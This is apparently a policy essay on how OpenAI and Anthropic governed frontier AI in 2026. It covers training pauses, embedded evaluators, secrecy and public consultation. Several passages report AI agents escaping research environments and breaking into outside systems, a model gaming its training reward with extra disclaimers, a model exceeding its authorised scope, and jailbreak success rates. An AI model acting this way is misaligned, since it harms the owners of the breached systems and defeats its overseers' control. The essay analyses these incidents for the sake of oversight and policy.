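One argument for the change is the familiar worry that pausing would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Another is that a promise Anthropic's leaders no longer meant to keep would have misled everyone who relied on it. But Anthropic will seldom have to pause under the new condition. Amodei has written that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic's leaders could nearly always say that their lead was too small to require a pause. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the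 Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a few insiders could have objected, but nobody outside the company could.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the race model, teams cut safety because a rival might get ahead. OpenAI's clause is milder because it applies only after a rival has released such a system.

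OpenAI was already rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Companies can change such documents whenever they like, and may keep more than one. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53. The rules California can enforce against Anthropic may therefore not be the ones its staff follow.

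### From the August pause to the release of Astra

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

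On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI assigns that level to a model that can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

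OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating but concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it began giving customers access to the model, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It reserved the model's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking failed 91.5% of the time against Astra and 59% of the time against Sol. In another, researchers gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and left ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

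This is a large improvement, but at a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI has further filters and watches suspicious accounts, so the true chance of obtaining serious help should be much lower. The cheating test also measures only the behaviour its designers thought to look for. Anthropic had tested its models before release too, and later admitted that those tests had not shown misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed.

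OpenAI's announcements use "we" throughout and name no one, so it is hard to tell who at the company decided to go ahead. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had the power to halt the release, but *Path to Astra* does not mention the committee, so readers cannot tell whether the committee examined the evidence. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. They could advise against a release, but the company did not need their consent.

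### The September pause and a shelved model

OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough to restart its largest training run on 28 August. About 23 days later, a research model got onto the internet. The judgment looks premature, even though the model may have had nothing to do with that run.

This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and its own internal use of its frontier models. During the 11-day pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly by finding previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses and found no escape route that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. The pause was worthwhile because it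 revealed holes that OpenAI's August review had missed.

The Straits Times reported that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity after a wider review of what its agents had done since July. So the publicly known incidents were only a small share of the total, even if most of the others were minor.

At the end of September OpenAI also gave up its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Shelving a planned product is a bigger sacrifice than delaying an experiment, so this is good evidence of restraint. But customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interest may well have favoured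 the same decision as its safety rules.

### What the companies did without being pushed

Companies have stopped costly work before anyone outside complained, which suggests that race pressure does not always win. The best examples are in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to earn rewards by fooling the training process. For instance, the model kept adding disclaimers so that the scoring software would rate it as more honest.

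By spring Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for defects. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped developing most new features, though no law required any of these steps.

These examples count against the pessimists, but perhaps less than they seem to. The freeze stopped changes to the tasks but did not stop training. Defective tasks also make a model less useful, so fixing them made commercial sense. Anthropic described all this on 31 August, when it had an obvious reason to look careful.

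Anthropic's precautions also failed to catch the first incident, which took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The review covered about 141,000 records, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), and found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth. At OpenAI, engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until July. OpenAI's disclosure therefore exposed a problem that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed, which is a benefit of having several developers, provided they are honest with one another.

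Anthropic then became the second leading developer to announce that it had paused some training, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Two weeks earlier, in a risk report, it had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI as "low", up from "very low". It had also disclosed that it did not plan to release an internal model called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the risk report also revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered the contractors' chats for 11 months. Anthropic was honest to publish this, but it is worrying that such an important safeguard could be missing for so long.

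### Signs of race pressure

One would expect companies in a race to spend less time on testing. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible, but automated tests mostly check for known problems, and one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

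In 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was safe to release 25 days after its first public warning about the model. Some testing had begun earlier, and OpenAI did slow down for safety, but this was still a short time to build and test defences for the first model at the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework.

Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in it. Competition can therefore spread good practices as well as make companies hurry, but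 it spreads only those that help to attract staff or customers.

### The calls to slow down

By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic distinguished pacing within one company, where leaders put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the industry, which requires governments to take part and outsiders to verify what companies do.

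Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's July incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Now he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

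His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

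Altman agreed about pacing and promised to adopt the first step. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work, and none of the three endorsed the whole plan.

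President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Others found it too weak. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wanted developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiated with China. He wrote that this "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands", Common Dreams reported, and he wanted democratic governments to set the agenda.

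Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan would make a regulator the single point of failure. He argued that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but never addressed how to align the officials who could shut it off. Large companies might also write the rules to keep out small ones. Those are serious dangers, but a regulator would at least answer to courts and elected legislators, unlike an executive who pauses or restarts a training run.

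### What has come of them

Amodei's first step has made the most progress. The second has led only to the voluntary White House accord of September, which covers outside audits but does not limit speed. On the third, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Both companies meanwhile kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company is using the time to improve security and has so far found more than 18,000 problems in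 its internal systems. If Freedom Bunker is right that no incident prompted the delay, it would be better evidence of foresight than any of the summer's pauses.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model to help develop future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Casar thinks this is not enough, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

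The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is a rough measure of race pressure. Amodei seems to think the longer wait is safer, but Anthropic imposes only about a fifth of it on itself while its competitors have no obligation to wait. He may also regard the 14 days as a trial that the company will extend.

### What the embedded evaluators can do

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. METR may also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News'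 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

So far only METR has this much freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

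OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within the access it gets.

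In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He also doubts that one assessor, Goodfire, is really an outsider, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers and the work resembles a contract to help them.

No evaluator at either company can stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an outsider at most laboratories can only ask, warn or publish. They contrast this with a rocket launch, where the controllers are polled and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. They want every company to name the person who can stop a training run, and to say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power.

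### Good judgment or goodwill?

The pauses of 2026 show some good judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of work when the evidence worsened, and OpenAI's September search found flaws. But the same few people decided when to stop, which fixes were enough and when to resume, and at least one of those decisions looks wrong in hindsight.

Their willingness has also not been tested very hard. OpenAI's two pauses were short, and much of its other work continued during the first. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its six-week delay (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Nobody knows what either company would do if a pause meant permanently losing the lead, and Anthropic's February rewrite suggests it wanted to leave that decision open.

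Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains how he would find out that it could not, and Anthropic needed three months and a competitor's disclosure to discover that its own models had broken into other people's systems.

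## Secrecy and classified channels in state decisions about AI

The US government took a larger part in decisions about AI in 2026 and made many of them in secret, as it had with nuclear weapons in 1942 and 1949. METR can publish most of what it finds inside Anthropic, but if a government agency tests the same model and classifies the results, the public may never learn that the tests happened.

### How a decision leaves public view

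| Channel | Who can still see inside | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classified contracts | Cleared officials and company staff, some members of Congress, and judges if someone sues | Congress can cut the money, and a court can strike down an unlawful order |
| Classified tests of models | The testing agency, and the developer if the agency shares the results | Advise against a release or ask for changes |
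| Trade secrets | Employees, and outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements | Warn the company; courts can demand documents in a lawsuit |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Employees, directors and any embedded evaluators; California's emergency office receives summaries of risk assessments | Directors can stop the use, and the others can raise concerns |
| Closed briefings | The legislators whom officials invite | Ask questions and object in private |
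| Talks between leaders | The leaders, their interpreters and a few aides | Aides can advise; the US Senate votes only if the result is a treaty |

Handing a document to the government does not make it public, because American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets as well as classified papers.

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). He also told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. In August officials met the largest developers to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the government would not publish the rules, which annoyed smaller developers. They had good reason to complain, since a company cannot easily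 prepare for a test whose rules only its larger competitors have discussed with the government.

Closed briefings are a weaker check than they sound. In 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed a few senior legislators on a secret surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, replied in a handwritten letter that he could not consult staff or lawyers and so felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope, and the public did not learn of his objection until more than two years later, after a newspaper had revealed the programme. A legislator briefed this way on an AI model would need an engineer's help even more than Rockefeller did.

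### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed its contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from the department's contracts. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), no American company had ever received this label, which the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

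Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March, four days after his announcement. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former national security officials later told the court he had decided first and found his reasons afterwards. The law required him to identify a specific threat and consider alternatives before acting. The dates support their account, though officials could have done some of that work before the announcement.

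Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful and that it unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1.

The majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the majority accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had warned that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers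 might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law applied only to companies with malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

The court also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Every developer trains its own models, so this part of the reasoning could apply to any of them. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

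The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. A chief executive's veto over military policy also concentrates power. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting, but says the decision on whether AI should pick bombing targets should rest with legislatures and treaties rather than on one executive's courage.

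The public could see only part of the arrangement. Anthropic's published constitution does not fully cover the specialised models it supplies to the military, so Claude's limits there depended on a contract negotiated in private. In March, after the government announced its ban, American forces still used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. Abiri, who cites several news accounts of this, says Claude was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove at once.

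Voters learned about the two disputed uses because the negotiations failed and Anthropic discussed them publicly. If the company had quietly agreed to them, there might have been no news story and no lawsuit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each would also have an internal team check that its controls worked and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them.

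The teams and auditors report to "an independent committee of the board of directors" at each company. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be.

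The board committee will be a stronger check at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg can use his own votes to replace the directors who will sit on it.

The accord acquired some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement:

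- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same date, it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The deadlines are an improvement, because journalists can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they still cannot learn what the auditor found unless the company chooses to publish it.

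Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At a meeting on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting but agreed to commission a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers.

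The force may still give the government information that the accord does not. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no law lets them punish it. Michael's department is also fighting Anthropic in court over the company's restrictions on Claude, so a developer might hesitate to tell him that a model had refused an instruction.

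The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which can coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. The department created the task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force brings the government closer to real sanctions, but prosecutors can act only if a company has broken an existing law, and breaking a promise in the accord is not a crime.

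### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen gives this timeline:

- OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August.
- It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.
- A few days later it published a list of incidents that left this one out.
- The public knew by 23 September, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had revealed it.

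OpenAI therefore waited at least ten days, and perhaps more than a month, before it told the government. The public found out up to 13 days after the government did, and at least 12 weeks after the break-in. OpenAI has since apologised.

The risk of tipping off attackers was a reason to delay telling the public, but not the people who run the portal and had to repair it. OpenAI had the information first and decided when to pass it on, though nobody had classified it.

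The accord would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI's board committee might have heard about the break-in sooner, but the accord does not require a company to tell the victim, and Michael's reporting system is for warnings to American officials. OpenAI also failed to notice at first that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the US securities regulator. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions. A duty to report known incidents would not have covered intrusions OpenAI didn't know about, which is a reason to give outsiders access to the records as well.

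### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If an AI agent had broken into a Chinese government system, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed this kind of danger in Washington in September. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. In their accounts of the agreement, the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI".

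The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end of the line. A stolen model, a hack by an AI agent and a market crash might all qualify. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the November talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before release.

The two presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for cooperation against AI's dangers and said that AI must always remain under human control. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a less cooperative position from Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed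 on basic safety measures, but this needs caution because the White House had not yet released its own account of the meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

The leaders were expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Meanwhile, legislators and AI companies have to work out from short official statements what the leaders have promised on their behalf. The governments could publish a definition of an incident without revealing anything sensitive, so that developers know what to report.

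### The case for secrecy

A trained model is a set of computer files, and someone who copies them obtains what may have cost the developer billions of dollars. The thief can then remove much of the model's safety training. Nobody can get the copy back, so a detailed public description of how a company guards its models could help a thief do permanent harm. Theft by a rival state would also narrow the gap between competitors, which may lead them to take more risks, as in the race model.

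Some findings are dangerous to publish. If testers learn that a model can break into the controls of a power grid, their report may contain instructions for doing so. Secret tests also stay useful longer, because developers who have seen the questions can train a model on them, even by accident.

Advisers need to be able to voice views that may turn out to be wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers changed their minds several times in a week, which would have been harder if newspapers had reported each position the next day. Engineers may also stop writing down their doubts if they expect a competitor's lawyers to read them.

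Diplomacy may need secrecy most of all. Kennedy privately traded the US missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, when a public trade might have divided NATO. Washington or Beijing would be reluctant to admit publicly that its AI agents had escaped and entered the other's systems, but might admit it on a private line in time to prevent retaliation.

These are good reasons to protect model files, attack methods, early drafts and negotiating positions, but much weaker reasons to hide that an agency tested a model or which official approved its use.

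### What the Moynihan Commission found

In 1997 a unanimous report to Congress by a bipartisan commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, treated government secrecy as a form of regulation. Secrecy governs what people may know rather than what they do, and although people can normally read other regulations, they often cannot tell that officials have withheld anything.

The commission argued that excessive secrecy leaves policymakers badly informed and prevents the public from holding them to account. It also makes real secrets less safe, because people stop taking classification seriously when officials apply it too widely. In his own history of secrecy, Moynihan argued that the army never told Truman that its codebreakers, whose work exposed Klaus Fuchs, were reading Soviet spies' messages. If he was right, secrecy kept important evidence even from the president.

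An agency that underestimates an AI model's abilities in a classified test may have no outside reader to find the mistake, and other agencies may rely on the result without seeing how the testers reached it.

The commission wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the value of disclosure against the harm. Under it, classification would normally have lapsed after ten years. Congress never passed the law, and ten years is in any case a very long time in AI.

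### Protecting the content without hiding the decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies write a record of each important decision before acting on it. The record would name the person who decided, set out the evidence and any objections, and state whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker and said whether anyone had objected and what happened afterwards, but did not name the objectors. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence, and would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything they withheld.

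A decision register would be a public list of such records. The United States already requires similar records for covert operations. The president must approve each operation in writing and inform Congress's intelligence committees, or at least eight senior legislators in exceptional cases. The legislators cannot veto the operation, but because the approval is in writing, the president cannot later deny it.

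Sometimes the existence of a decision is sensitive. If a register showed that the Pentagon had just approved a new hacking model, an enemy might guess that an attack was coming. The government could publish such entries after a fixed delay and, until then, publish only the number of them. A register would fail if leaders made their real decisions by telephone and filled in the record afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about this and add that the record must be able to lead to a correction or a penalty.

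Someone independent also has to read the classified material. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had access to classified files, examined the National Security Agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. By publishing this finding, the board tested an official claim without revealing methods that were still secret. But it began its review only after Edward Snowden had leaked the programme's existence, which is an argument for having a register as well as cleared reviewers.

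Reviewers also need protection from the people they review. Oppenheimer lost his clearance partly because of his advice on the hydrogen bomb, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. AI reviewers would be more independent if they had fixed terms and the agency under review could not withdraw their clearances.

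A register and a reviewer will miss some of what leaders leave out, so employees need a safe way to report it. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's staff warned managers about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. It does not protect every employee or cover every serious problem. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect more people.

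Employees who handle classified work cannot simply take their concerns to a newspaper. A 1998 law let intelligence staff take urgent concerns to an inspector general. The inspector general had 14 days to assess a concern, and the head of the agency then had seven days to pass it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump that the inspector general had found credible and urgent, and Congress received it only after a public dispute. Jay Clayton now holds the director's post and heads the Super Intelligence Force. A channel for complaints about AI should therefore let the inspector general send them straight to Congress.

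## Attempts to give the public a say in frontier AI

Reviewers with security clearances and inspectors general would let a few more insiders question decisions about AI. Companies and governments have also consulted ordinary people. These attempts differ in who chose the question, who took part, how far development had already gone, and whether the answer was binding.

### Anthropic's public constitution

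In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers used the answers to train a model.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public that AI would affect.

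Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a list of training rules could not achieve, which left 275 statements.

Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just short of the 0.723 needed for inclusion. This method prevents a larger group from overriding a smaller one. Suppose one group contains 80% of the voters and all of them agree with a statement, but only half of the smaller group does. The statement has 90% support overall but is excluded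 because it scores only 0.5.

The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." During training, an AI system used these instructions to judge pairs of answers, and its choices shaped the new model. The researchers trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's rules.

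| Test | Model with the public's rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher for every group |

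Huang and colleagues think the model trained on the public's rules sounded less like the public because those rules stressed impartiality, so it more often declined to give political opinions. But it answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful and harmless.

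The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules. They also did not let participants discuss the statements with one another, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. The scoring method is also limited for decisions about risk, because it favours statements that both groups already accept, and the hardest value questions divide people.

The public-rules model was an experiment, but Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that the models released in March 2024 had one new principle from the exercise, which told them to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023. Abiri is therefore slightly unfair when he writes that Anthropic's product side ignored the evidence from the experiment.

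His complaint applies more strongly to the constitution of January 2026, which replaced the list of principles with a long explanation of Anthropic's reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic said at the time that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but did not mention the public. It plans to consult more experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

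### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it announced it would form a team to build on the grantees' work.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge responses to questions on which people's values differ. Each participant ranked four responses to each of five to 20 questions and explained their choices. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that an AI model applying the Spec agreed with the participants' rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience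 and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public approval than it seems. Participants never read the Spec, and OpenAI chose the questions. The AI model that applied the Spec had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so its judgments might have matched the participants' whatever the Spec said.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI was less likely to change a rule in response to the public if the rule had higher authority within the Spec. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. OpenAI admitted that such a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. It promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Spec, but reported no test of how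 they altered a released model.

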